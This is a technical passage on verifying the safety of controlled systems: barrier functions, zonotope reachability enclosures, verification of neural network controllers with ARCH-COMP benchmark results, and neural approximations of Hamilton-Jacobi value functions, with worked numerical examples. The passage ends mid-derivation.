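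All tests of the method were in simulation. A cruise-control barrier that ignored air drag was safe but too cautious, and the repair removed the excess caution. A hand-made barrier for a quadcopter with six state variables led to crashes in some tasks and kept the quadcopter from reaching safe goals in others. The repair used only four of the six variables to save computation, and the quadcopter then avoided the crashes and reached its goals. The paper gives about six variables as the usual limit.

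### Choosing between barriers and reachability

Barrier functions are most useful where computing on a grid is infeasible. The 2019 survey describes a simulation of DURUS, a two-legged robot, walking across stepping stones. Two barriers keep the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, so it can land only on the next stone. To apply the barrier condition, a controller needs only the current values of h and its derivatives, and for most machines the condition is linear in u, so a safety filter can apply it many times a second.

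Choi and colleagues object that there is no general way to construct barrier functions. Engineers design them by hand for each application, often get a needlessly small safe set, and may find that no available control satisfies the barrier condition once the inputs have limits. The last problem also affects the survey's stepping-stone example. Its formulation puts no limit on the motors, so the proof holds only as long as they can deliver the torque that the controller calculates.

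For systems with up to about five or six state variables, there is little reason to rely on a hand-made barrier alone, because a grid computation includes the input limits and the disturbance from the start, and the resulting V can serve as h. For larger systems a barrier may be the only practical option, but its designer still has to show that the available control can meet the condition against the worst disturbance at every state in the set. This takes one line of algebra for the car, but for a walking robot it can be as hard as finding the barrier. Until this is shown, the function is what Tonkens and Herbert call a "candidate".

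## Enclosing the trajectories of a fixed controller

A barrier certificate can prove that a fixed controller is safe, but someone has to find one. A more direct method is to compute which states the system can reach under that controller. Once the controller is fixed, the disturbance is the only free input, so the forward reachable tube is enough to determine whether the controller is safe (section 2). Verification tools rarely compute this tube exactly, and instead compute an outer approximation called an *enclosure*. If the enclosure does not intersect the failure set, the controller is safe. An overlap is inconclusive, because the system may never reach the states in it.

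### Why tools do not compute the exact set

Many controlled machines are *hybrid systems*, which switch from one set of equations to another. The car is one if its autopilot brakes fully until the car stops and then holds it still. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it will reach a given state. The usual proof encodes a computer program in the system's variables, so an algorithm that could decide this would also be able to decide whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Ravi and Shyamasundar state in *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems* that the problem is undecidable even for a subclass of linear hybrid systems.

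In *Bounded epsilon-Reach Set Computation of a Class of Deterministic and Transversal Linear Hybrid Automata*, Kim (2012) names two exceptions with very simple dynamics. In timed automata every variable is a clock, and in initialized rectangular automata each rate of change only has to stay between fixed limits. Neither allows an equation such as v' = −0.5v, so they exclude most feedback control. Even an enclosure is hard to compute if the algorithm must always finish and make the error as small as the user wants.

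### One step with a zonotope

For linear systems, many tools represent sets as *zonotopes*. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₖ, called generators. It contains every point

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₖgₖ, with each a between −1 and 1.

In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, a program multiplies the centre and each generator by the matrix. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and combines the lists of generators. Both operations are exact and fast.

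Suppose the car starts 59 to 61 m from the wall at 19 to 21 m/s, and the controller applies u = −5 throughout, even after the car starts to reverse. The centre is (60, 20) and the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One second later

p⁺ = p − v + 2.5 + e₁  and  v⁺ = v − 5 + e₂,

where e₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and e₂ between −1 and 1. These ranges cover every way the disturbance can vary during the second.

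The centre moves to (42.5, 15). The generator (1, 0) stays the same, and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 1), because a car that started faster is now closer to the wall. The disturbance adds the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). The distance is therefore within 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 m of 42.5 m, and the speed is within 2 m/s of 15 m/s. Repeating the step gives the following ranges.

| Time | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|
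| 0 s | 59 to 61 m | 19 to 21 m/s |
| 1 s | 40 to 45 m | 13 to 17 m/s |
| 2 s | 25 to 35 m | 7 to 13 m/s |
| 3 s | 14 to 31 m | 1 to 9 m/s |
| 4 s | 7 to 33 m | −5 to 5 m/s |
| 5 s | 4 to 41 m | −11 to 1 m/s |
| 6 s | 5 to 55 m | −17 to −3 m/s |

These sets cover only whole seconds. To cover the times in between, a tool takes the convex hull of each pair of consecutive sets and enlarges it, because the path between them is curved. The car accelerates away from the wall at no more than 6 m/s², so within a one-second step its distance can dip at most 6/8 = 0.75 m below a straight line. The lowest distance in the table is 4 m, so the car always stays at least 3.25 m from the wall. After 6 seconds it is certain to be reversing, which completes the proof that the controller is safe. The true lowest distance is 3.875 m, which the car can reach after 5.25 seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the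 allowance for curvature would be less than a centimetre.

### How errors accumulate

The car's zonotope gains two generators per step, so it would have about 2,000 after a thousand steps. Tools limit the number by replacing the zonotope with a simpler one that contains it. This adds states that the system cannot reach, and the next step carries those states forward.

The resulting growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose a system rotates every state by 45 degrees per step, and a program draws an upright box around the result each time. Each new box is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as it was at the start. The braking car's states do not rotate in this way, and boxes would give the same ranges as in the table.

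For linear systems, the effects of the starting state and the disturbance add up, so a program can compute them separately. Wetzlinger and Althoff use a formula to compute what the disturbance in each time step contributes to the final set, then add the contributions, so an error in one is not carried through the later steps.

This makes very large linear systems manageable. ARCH, a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, runs an annual competition in which tools attempt shared benchmark problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for linear systems. CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, took about 20 minutes to bound the temperature at the centre of a heated block modelled with 125,000 variables. Neither of the two tools solved a version with a million variables. The problem is easier than its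 size suggests, because the block has no disturbance and the question concerns a single temperature. But CORA also solved a randomly generated problem with 5,000 variables and five uncertain inputs in 27 seconds, without manual tuning.

Wetzlinger and Althoff's backward algorithms, which handle a control and a disturbance together, can analyse linear systems with well over a hundred variables. The computation they require grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

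### Nonlinear dynamics

For a nonlinear system, a tool can use a linear approximation and treat its error as an extra disturbance, as in section 6. The tool makes a new approximation at each step, around the centre of the current set, instead of using one for a whole region. The error is roughly proportional to the square of the set's width, so it is tiny while the set is small.

However, a larger set has a larger error, which makes the next set larger still. Suppose that the half-width r grows only because of this error, according to r' = r². Then r = r₀/(1 − r₀t), which becomes infinite at time 1/r₀. An enclosure with a starting half-width of 0.1 is therefore useless after 10 seconds, even if the real trajectories stay close together. Halving the starting width doubles this time.

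Other tools use *Taylor models*, which describe the state as a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the error. JuliaReach picks an interval and checks whether it is large enough. If the check fails, the tool widens the interval or shortens the time step.

The nonlinear systems in the competition are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) includes a ten-variable model of a car following a planned path through traffic. CORA verified it in 152 seconds and a third tool, DynIbex, in 573 seconds. JuliaReach took 32 seconds, but it treated the disturbances as unknown constants, which is an easier problem.

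The method and the size of the starting set can affect computing time as much as the number of variables does. In a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, making the starting set ten times as wide increased DynIbex's time from 12 seconds to 30 minutes, while JuliaReach took about a second for either set. PRoTECT, which searches for barrier certificates, took 4.4 seconds to prove the same model safe for all time, although the benchmark required a proof covering only 20 seconds. On a pair of coupled oscillators, JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds and CORA took 571. CORA had to split the starting set into 13 parts and add two artificial switching surfaces to shrink the computed reachable set, which would otherwise have become extremely large.

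### Adding a neural network

A neural network controller alternates between multiplying by matrices and applying a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network can have thousands of bends, so tools bound its output instead of tracing each one. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, rely on a method called CROWN. For any box of states, it finds two linear functions with

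Φx + β ≤ k(x) ≤ Ψx + α

for every state x in the box. The method places each neuron between two straight lines and combines these lines through the layers. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between −a and b, where both are positive, one valid pair is

sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s(z + a), with s = b/(a + b).

Consider a controller with a single neuron, u = −ReLU(v − 10), which brakes only above 10 m/s. It reads the speed every half second and holds u constant in between. Without a disturbance, v⁺ = v + u/2. At speeds from 8 to 12 m/s, the neuron's input lies between −2 and 2, so s = ½. Substituting the two lines into the dynamics gives

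0.75v + 2 ≤ v⁺ ≤ 0.75v + 2.5.

The next speed is therefore between 8 and 11.5 m/s, compared with a true range of 8 to 11 m/s. Keeping only the range of the output, −2 to 0, would give 7 to 12 m/s, because it would include cases where a car at 8 m/s brakes and a car at 12 m/s does not. The tool then bounds the network again over 8 to 11.5 m/s and repeats the step.

| Time | True speeds | With linear bounds | With output ranges only |
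|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 to 12 m/s | 8 to 12 m/s | 8 to 12 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 8 to 11 m/s | 8 to 11.5 m/s | 7 to 12 m/s |
| 1 s | 8 to 10.5 m/s | 8 to 11.2 m/s | 6 to 12 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 8 to 10.25 m/s | 8 to 11.0 m/s | 5 to 12 m/s |

The true range shrinks as the controller slows the faster cars. The linear bounds capture part of this shrinkage, and without them the computed range keeps growing.

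Splitting the starting range at 10 m/s removes the error, because the neuron is always off in one part and always on in the other. A larger network has too many of these switching points to split at each one, so tools usually cut the box into a regular grid. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables split. Ten intervals per variable give 100 cells for two variables and a million for six.

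### Working backwards from the obstacle

Rober and colleagues describe a case in which forward enclosure fails to prove that a safe controller is safe. A network steers a robot above or below an obstacle, depending on where in the starting region the robot begins. Many tools enclose all the possible positions at each time in one convex set. Because this set is convex and contains positions on both the upper and lower paths, it also covers the obstacle between them. The *backprojection set* contains the states from which the network takes the robot into the obstacle. Its outer approximations do not intersect the starting region, which proves that the robot avoids the obstacle. The proof applies to a discrete-time model and does not cover the motion between time steps.

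A program cannot simply run the network in reverse. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0, its input could have been any number that is not positive, and the weight matrices often have no inverse. Rober and colleagues therefore use forward bounds. Suppose that the one-neuron controller must not bring the speed to between 11 and 12 m/s at the next step, and that u must lie between −5 and 5. Ignoring the network, some permitted control reaches the forbidden range from any speed between 8.5 and 14.5 m/s. Over these speeds, the bounds on the network give

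0.625v + 3.1875 ≤ v⁺ ≤ 0.625v + 3.75.

This interval overlaps the forbidden range only for speeds from 11.6 to 14.1 m/s, so the program keeps only those speeds. The exact answer is 12 to 14 m/s. A car starting at 8 to 11 m/s is therefore safe for one step, which was not clear before the program took the network into account. For earlier steps, the program uses the computed set as the new target, so errors also build up when working backwards. Rober and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear dynamics and demonstrate it on a system with six variables.

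If the target is a goal, the engineer needs an inner approximation instead. In the example, the program would keep only the speeds from 12.5 to 13.2 m/s, for which the whole interval lies in the target. *BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) computes inner approximations for nonlinear systems over several steps. It adapts a technique for finding how much an image can change before a classifier might change its label. For a controller, the corresponding calculation finds the nearest state that might miss the goal, so every closer state must reach it. The controller passes if the resulting sets together cover all the starting states. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on a single numerical example, which is little evidence of how well it scales.

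### Results for neural controllers in 2026

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks with neural controllers. CORA and JuliaReach took part again. The other two tools were CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's bounds with Taylor models, and immrax, which uses intervals and polytopes. The table gives the times three of the tools needed on ten problems.

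| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle reaching a goal | 4 | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
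| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | not proved | not proved | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | no result | not proved |
| Airplane | 12 | unsafe, 6.8 s | unsafe, 6.1 s | unsafe, 1.9 s |

Splitting the starting set can take a lot of computing time. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, while CORA needed about half a minute. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting box one hundredth as wide in each direction.

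In the navigation task, a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal. One of the two controllers was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the controller with standard training, which it could verify only by repeated splitting. Training a network with verification in mind can therefore make a later proof much easier.

The tools also quickly found unsafe controllers. For the airplane, each of the three found a starting state that leads to a violation. CORA and JuliaReach also confirmed the violation by rigorously enclosing the trajectory from that state. Another benchmark uses nine networks to advise a pilot on how to avoid a second aircraft. CORA and CROWN-Reach showed that the advice works for two of four initial climb rates if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. If the pilot always chooses the worst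 acceleration, the advice works for only one.

The networks in these benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the longest horizon is 40 seconds. Tools can analyse larger networks in isolation, so the difficulty comes partly from the repeated interaction between the network and the system. The cart-and-pole controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so the enclosure can grow at each of 500 steps. CORA could verify it only after shrinking the starting set to 40 per cent of its width in each direction.

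Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures on the spacecraft docking benchmark to its nonlinear safety condition, but the individual results suggest that growing error in the enclosure matters at least as much. CORA's enclosure exploded even though the spacecraft's own dynamics are linear, and JuliaReach verified the same safety condition after halving the range of starting velocities.

A proof also depends on how the model connects the network to the system. In the benchmarks the network acts at fixed intervals, but immrax models it as acting continuously. The single pendulum's controller violates its specification when it acts continuously, whereas the other three tools proved that it satisfies the specification when it acts at fixed intervals.

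The organisers used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025, and the tools proved or refuted essentially the same ones in both years. The main improvement was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

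## Learning the value function with neural networks

A neural network can replace the grid as well as the controller. It takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V, so the computer stores the network's weights instead of a value for every grid point. For a race car with five state variables, *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) used networks with about 70,000 weights, while the grid for the same problem had 91 million values. Finding the right weights is hard because V is known in advance only at the final time T, when it equals l. Some methods use the Hamilton-Jacobi equation as the training signal. Others come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

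### Training on the equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, sample random states and times and compute the residual of the network's V at each:

r(x, t) = min{ l(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V) }.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

|V(x, T) − l(x)| + λ|r(x, t)|,

where the first term applies only to samples at time T and the constant λ balances the two terms.

Suppose the network returns V = p − vτ, as if the car could not brake. At 45 m and 20 m/s with one second left, this gives 25 m. Since l − V is 20, ∂V/∂t is 20 and H is −16, the residual is min{20, 20 − 16} = 4. The correct value function gives 27 m and has a residual of 0. Reducing the residual in training can therefore move the network towards the correct value without anyone supplying that value.

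The term at time T is essential because a constant function V that is below l everywhere also has a residual of 0. Its derivatives are all 0, so ∂V/∂t + H is 0, while l − V is positive.

The loss depends on the gradient of the value function V, so the network must represent both V and its gradient well. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps from one piece to the next. DeepReach instead uses sine activation functions, whose derivatives are also smooth. With ReLU and two other common activation functions, the mean squared error was about ten times as large as with sine.

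Training also follows a *curriculum*. The network first learns l at time T, and the program then gradually extends the range of sampled times backwards from T, the same direction in which a grid solver works.

On the two-vehicle benchmark Air3D, DeepReach took 16 hours on one graphics processor and mislabelled 0.43 per cent of the volume. Bansal and Tomlin then solved the same game with all six original variables in 17 hours, with almost the same accuracy. They conclude that the computational effort depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of variables. A nine-variable game with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours. The learned tube included states from which the pursuer can make the evaders collide with each other. Merging the tubes for each pair of vehicles misses these states.

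### Small residuals and wrong answers

DeepReach can fail even on problems that look easy. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) tested it on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The problem's three variables are height, speed and a constant that sets motor strength. They found that DeepReach labelled far too many states as safe, and they warn that the learned value function can be far from the true one even when the training loss looks low.

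An extreme case with the car shows how this can happen. Suppose the network's output is −5 m for every state until 0.01 seconds before time T, then changes to equal l at T. Over a 10-second horizon, its residual is 0 for 99.9 per cent of the sampled times. For the other 0.1 per cent, the residual is at most l − V, or 50 m for a car within 45 m of the wall. The average residual is therefore no more than 0.05, yet the network labels every state unsafe. The curriculum makes this error less likely by concentrating the early samples near T, but a small average residual still does not prove that V is accurate.

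### Learning from one step at a time

Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator that returns the next state, x⁺. Over an infinite horizon and without disturbances, V satisfies

V(x) = min{ l(x), max_u V(x⁺) }.

Starting from an arbitrary guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until V stops changing can give the wrong answer. This update has many false fixed points, which are incorrect functions that it leaves unchanged. Any constant c below l everywhere is one, because min{l, c} = c. For a car parked 10 m from the wall, the update is V = min{10, V}. The right answer is 10, but a network that starts at −3 stays at −3.

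Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max_u V(x⁺) }.

This update is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to two different guesses shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. It therefore has only one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, the parked car's value goes from −3 to −1.7, then to −0.53, and gradually approaches 10.

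Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions and learned safe sets and controllers for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. In *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023), Li, Hu and colleagues prove that the contraction also holds with a worst-case disturbance and that the discounted value approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

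### What the discount costs

For any γ below 1, the fixed point can label a doomed state safe. Suppose that l is 10 now and −1 from the next step on, whatever the controller does. The true value is −1. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1,

which is positive. *λ-Reachability* (2026) notes that γ can stand for the probability that an episode continues. The discounted score therefore gives credit for the chance that everything stops before the crash.

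If failure is k steps away, and the safety margin l stays at 10 until then and drops to −1 at failure, the discounted value is 10 − 11γᵏ. This is positive when k is large enough, so the state is wrongly classified as safe. With a higher γ, this error occurs only when failure is further away, but learning is slower.

| γ | Doomed states labelled safe | Updates to cut an error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
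| 0.9 | 1 step or more before failure | 22 |
| 0.99 | 10 steps or more | 230 |
| 0.999 | 96 steps or more | 2,302 |
| 0.9999 | 954 steps or more | 23,025 |

With ten steps per second, even γ = 0.99 can make a state look safe when a crash one second later is unavoidable. Any error from discounting overstates safety, because the discounted update replaces part of min{l, V(x⁺)} with l, which is never smaller, so the discounted value is never below the true one.

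Multiplying the future value by γ instead would not help, because the parked car would then have V = min{10, γV}, whose only solution is V = 0. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) constructs a different contraction that keeps the level set V = 0 in the right place, and its numerical results agree closely with Hamilton-Jacobi solutions.

### Training against an opponent

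When the system has a disturbance, each update has to find the best control and the worst disturbance. ISAACS trains one network to choose the control, another to choose the disturbance and a third, the *critic*, to estimate the discounted value. The controller and the disturbance network play against each other in simulation. ISAACS updates the disturbance network more often than the controller, so that the disturbance network can adapt to the current controller. It also draws opponents from a leaderboard of earlier disturbance networks, which makes the controller less likely to specialize against one of them.

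Hsu and colleagues tested this on the five-variable race car, for which they could still compute V on a grid. The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4 per cent, and it wrongly labelled 20.4 per cent of states unsafe. Against the worst-case disturbance computed on the grid, the learned controller failed when started from 10.4 per cent of the truly safe states. It was still much more robust than controllers trained with random disturbances.

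The learned disturbance was weaker than the true worst case. Simulations with it wrongly classified as safe 12 per cent of the states from which the controller fails against the true worst disturbance. A controller that stays safe against the disturbance it was trained against may therefore still fail against another within the same bounds.

Training two opponents at once can also be unstable. Suppose the score is u × d, which the control tries to raise and the disturbance tries to lower. The solution is u = d = 0. If both follow their slopes in steps of 0.1, u becomes u + 0.1d while d becomes d − 0.1u. Each step increases u² + d² by 1 per cent, so the pair spirals outwards. After 100 steps, it is about 1.6 times as far from the solution as at the start. In ISAACS the critic changes at the same time, which is another possible source of instability. *MAGICS* (2024) accounts for how the three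 networks affect one another during training and proves local convergence, meaning that training settles if it starts close enough to a solution.

### Labels from simulated plans

Giving the network approximate values of V at some states can also stabilize training. Feng, Qiu and Bansal obtain these values from *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans by simulating many control sequences and choosing the best. For each sampled state, their program simulates 100 variations of a plan and keeps the best, ten times in a row. The lowest l along the final trajectory becomes the label for V. Apart from time-step errors, this label is never higher than the true value, because the program has found a plan that achieves it.

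The network first trains on the labels alone. It then trains on the labels and the residual together, using DeepReach's backward curriculum. Long plans are hard to optimize, so the program periodically makes new labels by simulating only 0.2 seconds and using the network's V for the remaining time. Finally, the program fine-tunes the network with a much larger penalty for false-safe errors.

The table shows how much of the state space each approach could certify as safe, using a statistical test that allows at most 0.1 per cent of the certified states to be unsafe.

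| Problem | State variables | Residual only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3 | 0% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Model race car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% |

For the drone, the true safe share is 26.2 per cent. Training on labels alone did badly there, even with about ten million samples, because the learned function was too noisy. The curriculum mattered most on the two larger problems, where removing it reduced the certified share to zero.

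This method does not handle disturbances. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) adds them by making two sets of labels. For one set, it computes the disturbance from the slopes of the current V and searches for the best control. For the other, it computes the control from those slopes and searches for the worst disturbance. Only V needs a network, which avoids the instability that separate control and disturbance networks can cause. But the labels can now be too high, because the slopes of a poorly trained V may produce a weak disturbance. The method was tested in simulation and on wheeled robots, drones and humanoids. *ConDR* (2026) points out that MADR penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, although only one sign is dangerous. One-sided training, covered in the next section, addresses this.

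Sampling better states may make labels unnecessary. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* presents Steer2Reach, which trains on the residual along simulated trajectories instead of at uniformly random points. The program uses the current V to choose the control and disturbance, and adds random noise to explore nearby states. Steer2Reach often matches MPC-guided training on safety measures without labels or a curriculum.

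### Trying the extremes instead of computing slopes

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) does not use the slopes of V. The best and worst inputs are usually extreme values, so for each input the program simulates one step with the highest value and one with the lowest, then compares V at the two resulting states.

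When the car is 60 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, one time step of 0.1 seconds brings it to 58 m. With d = 0 for the comparison, full acceleration brings its speed to 20.5 m/s and V to 5.5 m, while full braking gives 19.5 m/s and 10.5 m. The program chooses full braking because it gives the higher V. It finds the worst disturbance in the same way and trains a network to copy both choices. The training is then ordinary supervised learning instead of a contest between two learning opponents.

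The program also divides the horizon into windows, each with its own networks, and trains them in reverse order, starting with the window that ends at T. Half the training targets for V come from a single step with the chosen inputs, and half come from longer simulations that use the networks trained to copy those inputs. Before moving to an earlier window, the program corrects V against simulated outcomes and freezes the networks. The V from the finished window then gives the earlier window a fixed target at its end, as l does for the last window at time T.

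The main comparison covers four problems. In the narrow passage, two cars coming from opposite directions must get past a stranded vehicle within 8 seconds. In the gate problem, a quadrotor must fly through an opening while respecting speed limits. In the "publisher-subscriber" systems, one uncontrolled variable affects all the others, each of which has its own control.

| Problem | State variables | Measure | MPC-guided DeepReach | Reinforcement learning | Windowed method |
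|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow passage | 10 | successful runs | 2.5% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| Quadrotor gate | 13 | successful runs | 0.6% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | mean squared error | 0.007 | 1.717 | 0.006 |
| Publisher-subscriber | 80 | mean squared error | 0.026 | 5.886 | 0.023 |

The quadrotor's success rate is low partly because, from most random starting states, gravity makes it exceed the vertical speed limit whatever the controller does. Even a carefully tuned planner succeeded in only 2.1 per cent of runs.

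The narrow passage is the most convincing result, because the cars must coordinate early and the other methods almost always fail. The 80-variable result is less convincing, because each controlled variable forms a two-variable subsystem with the uncontrolled one, and the problem therefore splits into small pieces of the kind described in section 6. It tests whether training works with many inputs, but not whether the method can solve a problem with 80 strongly coupled variables.

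Feng, Sahin and colleagues also trained a network for racing, with an overhead image of the track as input. The image has 128 × 128 pixels, so the input contains more than 16,000 numbers, although the car has only a few state variables. Training on 20 simulated tracks took about an hour. The learned V overrode a poorly tuned controller when necessary. In 50 trials of 40 seconds, the car never crashed on either the training tracks or new ones, whereas the controller alone crashed in about half the trials. At 95 per cent confidence, 50 trials without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6 per cent.

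After further training on smaller tracks, the network kept a physical model car from crashing for ten laps of a track it had not trained on, at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the network's intervention, the car crashed three times on the first lap. The test shows that the learned V can tolerate delays and differences between the simulated car and the physical one. It does not test vision, because a laptop generated the images from a map of the track, and a motion-capture system measured the car's position.

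The method requires each input to affect the motion linearly. Because it considers only extreme inputs, it can miss the best action in discrete time. It also samples the whole state space, and Feng, Sahin and colleagues expect this to work poorly for high-dimensional tasks that involve contact with objects.

### A contraction without a discount

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction from the way they divide up time. Let Δ be the interval between stored times and σ the length of a short simulated step. They replace ∂V/∂t with

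[V(x, t + Δ) − V(x, t)]/Δ,

and H with the highest value over u of

[V(x + σf, t) − V(x, t)]/σ.

Setting the sum of the two to zero, solving for V(x, t) and including l gives

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), (1 − β)V(x, t + Δ) + β max_u V(x + σf, t) }, with β = Δ/(Δ + σ).

The program works backwards from T, so it has already computed V(x, t + Δ). The unknown V(·, t) appears on the right-hand side only multiplied by β, which is less than 1, so the update is a contraction. For the parked car with β = 0.5, the later value is 10, and each update replaces V with 5 + 0.5V. The only fixed point is 10, and each update halves the error.

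Reducing Δ and σ together makes the approximation more accurate without changing β. Making a discounted method more accurate requires moving γ towards 1, which slows learning. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their scheme converges to the true V as both steps shrink to zero.

The network adds its own error. Suppose that each update is accurate to within δ at every state, and that choosing controls from the learned V costs at most ε per update. A standard theorem then limits the eventual error in the value of the resulting controller to

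(ε + 2βδ)/(1 − β)²

for each stored time. With β = 0.5 this is 4(ε + δ), but with β = 0.9 it is 100(ε + 1.8δ). The formula does not give a safety guarantee in practice, because training checks only sampled states and cannot establish δ for all of them. Errors at one stored time also carry over to earlier ones.

Contract2Reach trains a separate network for each stored time. It concentrates samples near V = 0 by repeatedly halving the distance between a state labelled safe and one labelled unsafe. The training target is the lower of two estimates, one from the update above and one from a longer simulation, so a state counts as safe only if it is safe under both.

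On the vertical drone, 0.06 per cent of the states that Contract2Reach labelled safe led to failure, against 1.41 per cent for MPC-guided DeepReach and 81 per cent for the original DeepReach. On a 13-variable quadrotor, Contract2Reach did slightly worse than MPC-guided DeepReach, at 0.24 per cent against 0.14 per cent. None of these systems has a disturbance, and the theory does not include one either, so the results do not show how the method would perform against an adversary.

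### Measuring accuracy without the true answer

Researchers can compare a learned V with the true value function if the system can be solved on a grid or splits into small subsystems. Neither is possible for the 13-variable quadrotor, so they simulate it from many random states, use the learned V to choose the control, and check whether each outcome matches the label assigned by V to the starting state.

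Feng, Sahin and colleagues define the false-safe rate as the share of failed runs that V had labelled safe. It measures whether V agrees with its own controller, not whether V has found the largest safe set. A network that labels every state unsafe makes no false-safe errors, even if its controller is useless. In the narrow passage, MPC-guided DeepReach had a rate of 0 because it labelled none of the typical starting states safe. The windowed method succeeded from 99.7 per cent of those states, but its rate was 100 per cent because its V had labelled them all safe, so all 286 failures in 100,000 runs counted as false-safe. Feng and colleagues therefore also report how much volume a statistical test can certify.

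The average error can also be small when V is badly wrong in a region with little volume. In 40 dimensions, a box that covers 80 per cent of the range of every variable contains only 0.8⁴⁰, or about 0.013 per cent, of the total volume. A million random states would include about 133 from that box, so large errors throughout it could hardly affect the average.

Lee and colleagues therefore also examine the boundary of the safe set on 100 two-dimensional slices. They measure the distance between the predicted and true boundaries in the ten worst slices, and count how many slices have the wrong number of boundary curves. The table shows the results for the 40-variable publisher-subscriber system. Overlap is the volume that the predicted safe set shares with the one its controller achieves, divided by the volume of their union.

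| Method | Overlap | Labelled safe but failed | Boundary error | Slices with the wrong number of curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.927 | 6.60% | 0.566 | 58% |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | 0.983 | 0.25% | 0.424 | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.968 | 2.53% | 0.553 | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.963 | 3.04% | 0.350 | 27% |

MPC-guided DeepReach is best on both volume measures, but it draws the boundary with the wrong number of curves in 72 per cent of the slices and finds no boundary in 9 per cent. Contract2Reach places the boundary more accurately, although over ten times as many of the states it labels safe lead to failure. Which measure matters more depends on how the engineer uses V. If another controller drives the system and V is used to override it only at the last moment, the system will visit the boundary much more often than random sampling does.

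## Checking a learned value function

A low training loss does not prove that a learned V is accurate. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists verifying such approximations among the field's challenges. To use V as evidence of safety, an engineer has to know how far it can exceed the true value, or prove separately that the states it labels safe are safe.

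### Errors above and below the true value

Only a V that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe. *ConDR* tells errors in the two directions apart with the residual

r = ∂V/∂τ − H(x, ∇V),

where τ is the time left. This has the opposite sign to the training residual in the previous section. With these signs, the equation from section 3 requires r and V − l to be at most 0, and at least one of them to equal 0. A positive r means that V does not fall fast enough as the horizon lengthens, which can leave it above the true value.

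Suppose that a learned V never exceeds l, and that r is at most δ at every state and time. Let W = V − δτ. Subtracting δτ leaves the gradient unchanged, so H stays the same and

∂W/∂τ − H = r − δ ≤ 0.

Now let the control choose the u that attains the maximum in H. Whatever the disturbance does, ∇W·f is then at least H. The time left shrinks as the system moves, so W changes along the trajectory at the rate

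∇W·f − ∂W/∂τ ≥ H − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0.

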